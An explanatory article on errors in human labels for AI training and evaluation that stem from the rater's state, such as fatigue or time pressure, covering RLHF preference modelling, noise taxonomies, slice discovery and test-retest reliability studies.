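# Human label errors caused by the rater's state rather than by the item

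## What is a label error that comes from the rater's state?

Raters, the people who label or compare material for training or evaluating AI systems, sometimes make mistakes because of their own condition at the time rather than because of the material. Suppose a rater has to compare 200 pairs of chatbot answers in a day. Late in the afternoon she skims two answers to a question about a medicine and marks the one with the wrong dose as better. She would have caught the dose at nine in the morning. The item (the question with its two answers) is the same at both hours, but the rater's state is different. Her state is whatever about her and her working session affects the label and is not part of the item. A state-driven error is a wrong label that the same item would probably not have received from a rater in a better state.

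The case is invented, but image labelling offers a close parallel. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined the records of CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 of the workers, it fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first hundred images to the second, and half of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Harder images do not explain the falls, since other workers stayed accurate on the same ones. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered. If all the workers had the average accuracy, chance alone would produce a fall that large in perhaps one or two of them. The 18 workers are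 under 1% of the total, so the records show that such falls happen, but not that they are common. The photographs also had known right answers, which comparisons of chatbot answers often lack.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Comparisons like those in the opening case are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula for that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the solution, later named RLHF, to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from comparisons between behaviours.

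Developers usually train language models on human preferences in three stages. First, they fine-tune a pretrained model on curated prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developers use these preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned version. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

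The record of a comparison usually contains little about the rater's state. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each comparison as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 if she preferred y₂. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets available for analysis often also include timestamps and sometimes a rater identifier, but usually nothing about time on task, breaks, workload or the content she saw before. An analyst might learn that the rater chose the answer with the wrong dose at ten to five, but not that it was her 180th pair of the day.

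To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With scores of 2 and 1, it is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training estimates the gap from raters' preferences. If 73 of 100 raters prefer y₁, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

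The other 27 raters need not have made a mistake. Liu and colleagues interpret the probability as the share of a whole population that prefers y₁, and each label as one draw from that population. But a rater who would have agreed with the 73 in the morning and agrees with the 27 in the afternoon produces the same Z as a rater who sincerely disagrees with the 73.

### What the chance of an error may depend on

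Write y for the correct label and ỹ for the one the rater recorded. Models of label error differ in what they allow the probability of a mismatch to depend on. The most restrictive allow only the true class:

P(ỹ ≠ y | y)

In symmetric label noise, every label has the same fixed probability of flipping. Class-conditional noise gives each class its own error rates, so raters may mistake a cat for a dog more often than a truck for a dog. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that both types ignore the properties of individual examples, so a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one. When raters compare two answers, the only classes are "left is better" and "right is better", so error that depends only on class amounts to a habit of clicking on one side.

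Letting the item x matter gives

P(ỹ ≠ y | y, x)

The standard example in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) is medical diagnosis from images, where accuracy depends on the quality or difficulty of the image. The paper also requires that, for any one image, the chance of missing a disease that is present and the chance of reporting one that is absent sum to less than 1. If the sum were exactly 1, the label would carry no information about that image, and if it were above 1, it would be better to believe the opposite of the label.

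Raters also differ from one another in lasting ways. With i for the rater, the probability becomes

P(ỹ ≠ y | y, x, i)

*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) gives each rater a separate function from items to label probabilities. Error that depends only on the item is the special case with a single rater. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) illustrate lasting differences between raters with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks the claim true on two occasions, and a rater without that knowledge marks it false both times.

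The state s of the rater at the moment of labelling completes the list:

P(ỹ ≠ y | y, x, i, s)

Chew and colleagues use the example of the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth. The same rater marks it true on one occasion and false on the next because she is tired or distracted. Mou and colleagues use an image's position in the sequence as a proxy for the rater's state, and hold the correct answer fixed while the rater's accuracy changes.

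In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (2010), Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider built a model that tracks a rater's changing accuracy. Even so, *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) claims that existing methods all assume stable label quality.

For preference labels, Liu and colleagues in effect use a two-state model, in which the rater either judges the pair carefully or picks at random. Suppose she chooses the better answer 95% of the time when she is careful, but in the late afternoon she picks at random on one pair in five. Her accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so her error rate rises from 5% to 14% with no change in the items.

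In that example the lapses fall on easy and hard pairs alike, but real lapses may not. Chew and colleagues treat the error as the sum of β for the item, ρ for the rater's lasting tendencies, and σ for the situation, but they let σ vary with the item as well as with the rater and the occasion. That seems right, since a tired rater may still get short pairs right and fail on long ones. The strength of this interaction between state and item also affects whether slice discovery, an automatic search for groups of similar items with unusually many errors, can find the mistakes.

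### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Research on human judgment also divides this variability into types. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use "noise" for variability in judgments that should be identical. If two judges sentence the same ten defendants, one may be harsher on average, which is level noise. They may also rank the cases differently, for example because a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders, which is stable pattern noise. Finally, one judge may sentence the same case differently on different days, which is occasion noise. In a summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe such a judge as tired, in a bad mood or in a hurry on some days and rested and attentive on others.

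Level noise occurs when one rater generally gives higher marks than another. Comparing two answers removes most of it, because a lenient rater scores both higher and the difference between them stays the same. Stable pattern noise remains, such as when one rater likes brevity and another likes thoroughness. The afternoon mistake about the dose is occasion noise, the part caused by the rater's state. It may well be smaller than pattern noise, since Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds.

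A rater's state can also cause bias, where most raters err in the same direction, rather than random noise. If most raters work long shifts, and tired raters lean towards whichever answer is quicker to read, their labels will agree with each other but be wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that averaging over many raters would not remove a persistent bias of this kind, even when each works independently. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the effect in preference data.

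Occasion noise is hard to measure because separating it from a rater's habits takes repeated labels from the same person. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, applied the scheme to labels used to test AI systems, such as whether a simple sentence describes something plausible. They computed level noise as the standard deviation of the raters' average labels, so three raters who call 50%, 60% and 70% of the sentences plausible would show level noise of about 8 points. They found level and pattern noise both in the laboratory and among online workers. They left occasion noise in the remainder because it was difficult to separate out. Each rater labelled a given item at most once, so one cannot tell from her label whether she differs from her colleagues out of habit or because of a bad afternoon.

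### Error and disagreement

All four formulas contain y, the correct label. In practice, y is a gold label (a label people trust as correct, usually because they spent more to obtain it) or at least an agreed standard. CIFAR-10H has one, but Liu and colleagues note that preference tasks typically have no true label, because raters may legitimately want different things.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines a label error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. Variation that reflects real ambiguity or differing values is not error. The paper cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than 25% of those cases were pure error. If that is roughly right, counting every minority vote as a mistake will overstate the error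 rate several times over. Tiredness is clearly an invalid reason for preferring an answer, so mistakes caused by the rater's state count as errors, but the record does not show the rater's reason.

One way to identify these errors is to ask the raters. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a procedure in which raters judge how one sentence bears on the truth of another, explain their labels, and later validate labels, including their own. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it no longer supports it. The paper acknowledges that the field still lacks a theory for telling error from plausible variation. Consulting experts is not a reliable alternative. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which expert labels often failed to resolve the crowd's disagreements and added new ones that reflected the experts' professional perspectives.

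Where no shared standard exists, Chew and colleagues allow each rater her own correct label for each item. An error is then a label that departs from her own settled view, so a rater's state can cause errors even in matters of taste. If she gives an item one label in the morning and a different one in the afternoon without having changed her mind, at least one of the two is wrong, though we can't tell which from the reversal alone.

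However, the rater may have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the context suggests. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no view about which of two poems is better, her afternoon label depends on her state but is no more mistaken than her morning one. The wrong dose is still an error, because it can be checked in a reference book.

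### Five causes

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists memory limits, decision fatigue, lapses of attention, cognitive load and insufficient expertise among the sources of random human error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes labels that drift over time and a preference for fluent wrong answers in its table of common faults in preference data. Most of these problems fall under five causes: fatigue, time pressure, item order, missing expertise, and persuasion by the answer being judged.

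Fatigue, time pressure and the order of items are mostly independent of the item being rated. A rater can see the same pair of answers at nine in the morning or five in the afternoon, with ten minutes to spare or one, and after a run of good answers or bad ones. But the item does have some effect, since long answers are tiring and take more time to read.

Errors from missing expertise and from persuasion depend on both the rater and the item. A rater who knows no pharmacology may judge jokes well and dosage questions badly, because her lack of knowledge matters only for items that require it. Rest does not supply the missing knowledge, which is why Chew and colleagues class medical expertise with the lasting traits. These errors are still state-driven in the wide sense, because a rater who had the knowledge would probably have labelled the same item correctly. Persuasion is tied even more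 closely to the item, because a confident, well-written answer with the wrong dose can lead even a fully alert rater to believe it and choose it.

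## Why can the inputs alone not show where these errors are?

A company that doubts its preference labels can get gold labels for some of the items and look for what the mislabeled ones have in common. Many might be questions about medicines, for example, or pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. This search can work well when the items cause the errors, but when the rater's state causes them, it may find nothing or find a real pattern that points to the wrong remedy.

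### How slice discovery works

Researchers have automated this kind of search for image classifiers. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can have high average accuracy and still make many mistakes on patients without a chest drain. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a drain, and the classifier has learned to use the drain as a sign of the condition. The X-rays without drains are a slice, a group of items that share a recognisable feature. Hospital records may not mention the drains, so a slice discovery method has to find the group from the images.

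Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar items lie close together. Two questions about drug doses would be near each other and far from a request for a limerick.
2. Compare each answer with the gold label and mark it right or wrong.
3. Cluster the items, usually with the error marks as part of the input, so that a cluster tends to contain similar items with similar mistakes.
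4. Rank the clusters by error rate and have a person look at the worst ones for a common theme.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, stated formally what the search is for. Let h be the model, S a variable that is 1 for items in the slice and 0 for all others, and ℓ a measure of performance such as accuracy. The model underperforms on the slice if

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

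So accuracy inside the slice has to be more than ε lower than accuracy outside it, and they set ε at 10 percentage points for the models they trained. If accuracy outside the slice is 90%, for example, accuracy inside it has to be below 80%.

A random set of errors would also qualify, because accuracy on it is zero, but nobody would learn anything from it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person can understand. Their method, Domino, describes each cluster by a typical embedding, a typical true label and a typical prediction. A weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

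Other methods define coherence differently. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and calculate the average number of links per item that stay inside the slice. They then search for a set of limited size with both high losses and many internal links. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". To find the reason, they estimate how much the loss on a test item would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. They then cluster test items that depend on the same training examples.

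These methods miss many weak spots even on the problem they were built for. Domino found 36% of the 1,235 known slices in its own benchmark. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave classifiers known weak spots by training them on deliberately mislabeled groups of images. Four methods found 43% to 88% of the weak spots on synthetic pictures. On real photographs, they found 9% to 48%, even with a more lenient definition of success.

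A slice is also useful only if it leads a person to the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students. Each student looked at 12 groups of photographs on which an object detector had done badly and described where it seemed to fail, for example on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They could test 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. Among those, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for slices from a method called PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant.

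Coherence was a poor guide to whether a student's description of a slice was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice fitted the description, it was still correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods' slices overall. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices the two methods produced.

### Putting a rater in the model's place

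All of these methods look for a trained model's mistakes. One can apply them to human labels by comparing the rater's label, instead of the model's prediction, with the gold label, and the formulas still work. A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same prediction every time, so something in the images always separates the errors from the correct predictions, even if no person could name it. However, a rater may label the same pair correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon, and then nothing in the pair separates the error from the correct label.

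Existing methods can partly identify where wrong labels are when they are concentrated in one kind of image. To build part of their benchmark, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of the items in one subclass, or slice, then trained a model on the data. Yu and colleagues later compared methods on slices of this type. Of the ten items that each method ranked highest, 51.7% belonged to the true slice for Domino and 60.6% for their own method. Tired raters, however, may spread their wrong labels over everything they label, rather than concentrating them in one slice as the experimenters did.

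### The error map

Let e(x) be the probability that item x receives a wrong label, averaged over the states in which raters label it. This function is the error map:

e(x) = Σₛ P(error | x, s) · P(s | x)

Here P(error | x, s) is the chance that a rater in state s mislabels item x, and P(s | x) is how often raters are in that state when they label x.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) similarly writes the probability of preferring one answer to another as an average over "hidden context" z, which is anything that affects a preference label but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week, when the model does not use the date. In this formula, z has the same distribution for every pair of answers, whereas P(s | x) in the error map may differ from item to item.

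The state disappears from the map under two assumptions. The first is that states are independent of items, so P(s | x) = P(s). A rater is then no more likely to be tired when she gets a question about doses than when she gets a limerick. The other is that a state adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate on every item:

P(error | x, s) = b(x) + d(s)

where b(x) is the error rate of a fresh rater on item x and d(s) is the increase due to the state. Substituting both into the error map gives

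e(x) = Σₛ [b(x) + d(s)] · P(s) = b(x) + Σₛ d(s) · P(s) = b(x) + D

D is the same for every item. If raters are tired half the time and tiredness adds 20 points to the error rate, D is 10 points for both the doses and the limerick. The average error rate of any slice is the average of b(x) over its items, plus D, so tiredness doesn't change how the slices rank.

A better embedding does not help, because an embedding is a function of x. Any cluster in it is therefore a set of items, and D is the same for every set. More data does not help either, because even an analyst who knew e(x) exactly could not separate D from b(x). Raters who never tire but are always D points less accurate would produce the same e(x). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses a statistic that is zero when all items of a class have the same error probabilities and grows as they differ.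 If b(x) depends only on the class, fatigue that raises every item's error rate by D leaves the statistic at zero, however many errors it causes.

The result applies only to the part of the error that comes from the state. Differences in b(x) remain visible, so a search can still find ambiguous questions that fresh raters get wrong. It also applies only to functions of x, and some methods use the recorded label too. In the simplest version of the method by Wang and colleagues, two examples are likely to end up in the same slice when

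(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

is large, where x is the model's last-layer representation of the example, y its label and p the probabilities that the model predicts. A label that contradicts a confident prediction makes y − p large, so this kind of clustering might collect suspicious labels. But it would put a tired rater's slip together with a fresh rater's slip on a similar item, and so would not reveal the state.

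### An example with 5,000 labels

Suppose raters label 5,000 equally difficult items in random order. In the first half of their sessions they are fresh and get 10% of 2,500 items wrong. In the second half they are tired and get 30% of the other 2,500 wrong. A supervisor who sorts the labels by session half sees 250 errors in the first half and 750 in the second. If the error rate were the same in both halves, she would expect 500 errors in each, with a standard deviation of about 14, so chance cannot explain the gap.

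Suppose she sorts by content instead, into 50 slices of 100 items. Each slice has about as many labels from when the rater was fresh as from when the rater was tired, so each should have about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The largest of 50 counts is usually a little over two standard deviations above the average. By chance alone, then, the worst slice will have about 29 errors and the best about 11.

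In roughly two out of five datasets like this one, at least one slice would reach 30 errors and meet Domino's condition with its 10-point margin. Even so, a ranking from 29% down to 11% looks like a discovery, especially if the worst slice happens to be mostly about tax law.

Finer slices make the problem worse. With 500 slices of 10 items, the worst slice would typically have 6 or 7 wrong labels out of 10. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which groups errors by concepts people named in advance, notes that researchers often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb, even though this number strongly affects the result.

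The calculation also assumes that the supervisor fixed the slices without looking at the errors, but most slice discovery methods use the errors to form them. Plumb and colleagues describe a model with 90% accuracy on photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would make it seem that the model always fails on such photographs. A method could likewise draw its boundary around the tax questions that tired raters happened to get wrong.

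The supervisor therefore needs to check the slice on labels that she did not use to find it. Suppose she searches half of the data, with 50 items per slice. She expects 10 errors in each slice, but the worst will have about 17, or 34%. In the other half, she should expect the same slice to have only about 10. The difference between fresh and tired labels does not shrink in the second half, since each half contains about 125 errors from fresh raters and 375 from tired ones.

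The new photographs that Johnson and colleagues collected served the same purpose. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a statistical check into the search. It notes that strictly dividing items into members and non-members is sensitive to fluctuations in error rates, so it tests whether errors become steadily more common as items fit a description better. A description that matched a few errors by chance would be unlikely to pass this test.

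Such checks protect only against chance results. A slice can pass them and still be misleading, because either of the two assumptions behind the constant D may be false.

### Fatigue may affect hard items more

Suppose fatigue raises the error rate from 5% to 10% on easy items and from 15% to 45% on hard ones, and raters are tired half the time. The average error rate is then 7.5% for easy items and 30% for hard ones. A good embedding could separate the two groups, and the difference in error rates would also appear in new labels. An embedding can therefore sometimes locate errors caused by fatigue.

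But a supervisor who sees 30% errors in the slice of hard items will probably blame the items or the guidelines. Fresh raters would get only 15% of these items wrong, so half of the errors in the slice are due to fatigue. If half of the 5,000 items are hard, the expected total is about 938 errors. Giving raters the hard items while they are fresh and the easy ones when they are tired would reduce the total to 625 with the same people and hours, but a supervisor looking only at the slice would have no reason to change the schedule.

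Some interaction of this kind is probably normal. Chew and colleagues use a sum on a latent scale, so a given amount of fatigue multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor on every item instead of adding the same number of percentage points. If fatigue raises the error rate on an easy item from 5% to 10%, it multiplies the odds by about 2.1. The same factor raises a 15% error rate to 27%, an increase of 12 points instead of 5. The assumption that fatigue adds equal percentage points is therefore a limiting case, closest to true when fatigue is mild or the items are similar in difficulty.

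The effect of a rater's state may be too small to see in the labels. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to the judgments of four raters on 500 pairs of sentences. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between raters and 0.05 between trials. If a trial is one standard deviation worse than average, the odds of an error rise by a factor of about 1.25. This raises a 5% chance of error to about 6%, and a 15% chance to about 18%. In a slice of 100 labels, chance alone produces larger differences. But the study did not compare tired raters with rested ones, so it does not measure how strong the effect of fatigue is over a long shift.

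There is good evidence that human errors cluster by content. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) describes "noise clusters", regions of an embedding where items that are hard to label lie close together. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected three labels from online workers for each of 50,000 small photographs. About 18% of the labels were wrong. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters and found that the pattern of mistakes, meaning how often images were mislabelled and as what, differed between clusters of the same class. If only the class mattered, all clusters of deer, for example, would have similar patterns. A test rejected the class-only explanation with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, though that figure probably overstates the certainty because the test treated ten altered versions of the same images as separate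 observations.

The experiment assigned tasks to workers at random, so it is unlikely that certain images went to worse workers. But the experiment does not show why the workers made mistakes. The clusters would look the same whether a blurred deer was equally difficult for everyone or mainly difficult for workers in a hurry.

Missing expertise is an extreme case of interaction. Suppose half the raters know pharmacology and get 10% of dosage questions wrong, while the others get 40% wrong, and both groups get 10% of everything else wrong. Dosage questions then form a slice with a 25% error rate. The slice shows which topic needs attention, but finding the raters who need it takes separate information about them, such as the rater features in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021). Averaging over raters to get e(x) discards that information.

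### The schedule may link states to items

Even if fatigue has the same effect on every item, some types of item will have more errors if raters label them more often while tired. Suppose a company releases medical questions after lunch, so that tired raters label 80% of them but only 40% of the other items. If raters mislabel 10% of items when fresh and 30% when tired, the error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26% for medical questions and 18% for the rest, even though the medical questions may be no harder to label.

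If the company takes its held-out labels from the same schedule, they will also have an error rate of about 26% on medical questions, so a held-out check will not expose this mistake. The supervisor would need raters to relabel a sample of medical questions and other items in random order. If the schedule caused the difference in error rates between them, that difference should then disappear.

Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a similar link in real preference data, involving instructions instead of fatigue. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines two sets of comparisons, one from raters instructed to prefer helpful and honest answers and the other from raters instructed to prefer answers that did not comply with harmful requests. Someone who saw only the pooled prompts and answers might conclude that the same raters valued help less when a request was harmful, even though the two sets of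 labels followed different instructions.

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. The range was wide where the two objectives conflicted, which shows that inputs can reveal a hidden influence that varies with the items. But a wide range does not identify the influence, because it could also come from raters who disagree or are sometimes tired.

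### The item may produce the state

An item can also change the state of the person reading it. Suppose raters skim 60% of pairs with long answers but only 20% of pairs with short ones, and that they get 30% wrong when they skim and 10% wrong when they read carefully. The error rate is then 22% for long pairs and 14% for short ones. Random assignment does not remove this difference, because raters would skim long answers more often at any hour. Comparing error rates by length is useful to the supervisor here, since shorter answers or more time per pair might help.

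Evidence on length is mixed. Chew and colleagues expect longer texts to take more effort and cause more errors, but in their sentence pairs, average sentence length had no significant effect on whether a label differed from the consensus. When they defined an error as a label that the same rater later rejected, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of an error by 14%, but this effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero once they accounted for ambiguity. Sentence pairs are also a weak test of length, since comparing two full chatbot answers takes much more reading.

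Fatigue from a long answer may also carry over to the next item. If a rater reads two essays and then carelessly compares two limericks, the error appears in the label for the limericks. When the order is random, any kind of item can follow the essays, so an analyst cannot find the cause by searching the features of the mislabeled items. The analyst would need to know what the rater saw earlier.

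Persuasion is the clearest case of an item producing the rater's state, because a confident wrong answer raises e(x) at that item no matter when or in what order the rater sees it. But the search succeeds only if the embedding captures the relevant feature. Plumb and colleagues found that all four methods were worse at finding weak spots that depended on where a square appeared in the picture. Similarly, an embedding that mainly reflects topic might place a cautious answer and an overconfident one about the same medicine close together.

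### When each cause leaves a trace

The cause of state-driven errors and the way the company organises the work determine whether a search through the inputs can find them. In the table, "no trace" means the cause does not change how slices rank by error rate, although chance may make some slices look worse.

| Cause | No trace in the inputs if | Trace in the inputs if | Likely misreading of the slice |
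|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Items come in random order and fatigue adds the same error to all of them | Fatigue affects hard items more, some topics come late in the session, or long answers tire the rater as she reads | The items are too hard or the guidelines unclear |
| Time pressure | The rush is unrelated to content and costs the same accuracy on every item | A fixed time limit is too short for long pairs, or a deadline falls on one topic | Long answers or that topic are inherently confusing |
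| Item order | The order is random and earlier items affect all later ones equally | Some items always follow the same kind of item, or close comparisons are easier to sway | The item itself is ambiguous |
| Missing expertise | The knowledge that raters lack matters equally for all items, which is rare | Some topics need knowledge that many of their raters lack | The topic is hard for everyone, when other raters could judge it |
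| Persuasion by the answer | All items are equally likely to mislead, which is rare; an embedding that ignores style can also hide a real trace | Wrong answers that share a style, such as a confident tone, win raters over, and the embedding captures that style | Raters really prefer that style |

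## Does the same rater give the same label twice?

When searching the inputs does not show where the errors are, a supervisor can ask a rater to label some items again. The items and the rater's lasting habits stay the same, so any change in a label probably comes from the rater's state.

Agreement between different people cannot show whether the same rater would give the same label twice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to compare pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. They chose the same answer as the dataset's original raters only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu suggests that many labels may be unstable, but the figure would be the same if everyone had firm preferences that differed on 44% of the pairs. High agreement is not conclusive either, because raters who are all tired may make the same mistakes.

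### What a second label can reveal

Test-retest reliability is how often a rater gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. Suppose she has a settled label for each pair of answers and departs from it with probability q on each occasion, independently. Her two labels differ if she departs from it once but not twice:

P(labels differ) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If a rater's two labels differ on 20% of pairs, then q, her chance of departing from her settled label on each occasion, is (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 11%. Out of 1,000 pairs, she departs from it on about 113 each time. On about 13 pairs she does so both times, so her labels agree and the retest doesn't detect the error.

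The formula assumes that q is the same for every pair. If she wavers on some pairs more than others, a 20% disagreement rate implies a higher average q. At the extreme, she might choose at random on 40% of the pairs and never waver on the rest. She would then contradict herself on half of that 40%, which is 20% of all pairs, and q would average 20%. So the average q is between 11% and 20%, provided that she gives her settled label at least half the time on every pair. In the extreme case, though, "settled label" means little for 40% of the pairs, because she has no view about them.

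A retest also misses errors in the settled label. A rater who knows no pharmacology may choose the answer with the wrong dose both times. Suppose her settled label is wrong on 10% of pairs and q is 11.3% on every pair. She still contradicts herself on 20% of pairs, but her error rate is 0.9 × 11.3% + 0.1 × 88.7%, or about 19%.

Errors caused by a rater's state can also recur. If she favours the shorter answer whenever she is tired, and both sessions come at the end of a long shift, her two labels will match. To reveal these errors, the second session has to take place when she is in a different state, not just on a different day.

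A retest could help show whether the 44% disagreement in Wu's result comes from inconsistent raters or from raters with different preferences. If all the raters had the same settled labels, the formula puts q at about 33%, and each rater would contradict herself about 44% of the time. Raters with firm but different preferences would almost never contradict themselves.

### How rarely researchers check

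Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers measured test-retest reliability. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) cite this count in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. The share is less than 0.07%, but many of the papers had no reason to measure test-retest reliability, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge. It must be higher among studies that collected human labels, though this count doesn't show how much higher.

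More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation, where people mostly judged the quality of translations. Fifteen of the 56 lack the information needed to work out the delay between the two labels. In most of the others, raters repeated items within the same session. Such repeats can catch a momentary lapse, but a rater who is tired the first time is probably still tired the second time, and she may remember her earlier answer.

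Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Four blamed fatigue for some errors, but very few had measured test-retest reliability. When asked about it, one replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Two others thought measuring it had benefits that other checks lack. One of these two pointed out that a rater's understanding of a concept changes as she labels, so a changed label may reflect learning rather than a slip.

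There is little data on whether raters give the same preference label twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely contain two ratings of the same output by the same person. Most of the evidence on retests therefore has to come from other kinds of labelling.

### What retests have found

Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest on four tasks. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items the original raters had often disagreed on, and recruited 30 online workers. Sixteen completed both rounds, two weeks apart, and on average gave the same label on 74.2% of the items.

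Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied a single expert over a longer period. The expert divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "preparation" or "exchange". The expert did this three times for each myth. Shvets measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree completely.

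| Study | Task | Raters | Delay | Same rater, two occasions | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Is the text offensive? | 16 | Two weeks | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 16 | Two weeks | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | Two weeks | 72.6% | 58.6% |
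| Abercrombie and colleagues | Does an expression refer to something? | 16 | Two weeks | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Shvets | Where does each segment of a myth begin? | 1 | Five weeks to ten months | κ = 0.47 to 0.73 | Not applicable |
| Shvets | Which of seven functions does the segment have? | 1 | Five weeks to ten months | κ = 0.17 to 0.29 | Not applicable |

Raters contradicted themselves on 25.6% of items when labeling offensiveness, which has only two possible labels. By the formula, q averaged at least 15%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary items, because people had already disagreed about these.

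All 16 workers were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. The least consistent gave the same label twice on 67.5% of items, and the most consistent on 81.5%. With 200 items per person, chance alone would give the workers' rates a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 4.3.

Two different raters disagreed about offensiveness on 31.7% of items, not much more than the 25.6% on which a rater disagreed with herself. If q is the same for everyone and on every item, two raters' settled labels would differ on only about one item in eight. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency. Sibony and Sunstein's view that stable differences between judges are often the largest source of noise does not seem to fit this task.

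But the rater's state explains only part of the inconsistency over two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which consistency fell steadily as the delay grew. Li and colleagues (2010) asked people to match words in translated sentences, with delays of one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. A rater is no more likely to be tired after a month than after a week, so the trend probably comes from fading memory or changing views. Short delays therefore tend to hide the effects of a rater's state, because she remembers her answer, while long delays tend to exaggerate them, because her views may change.

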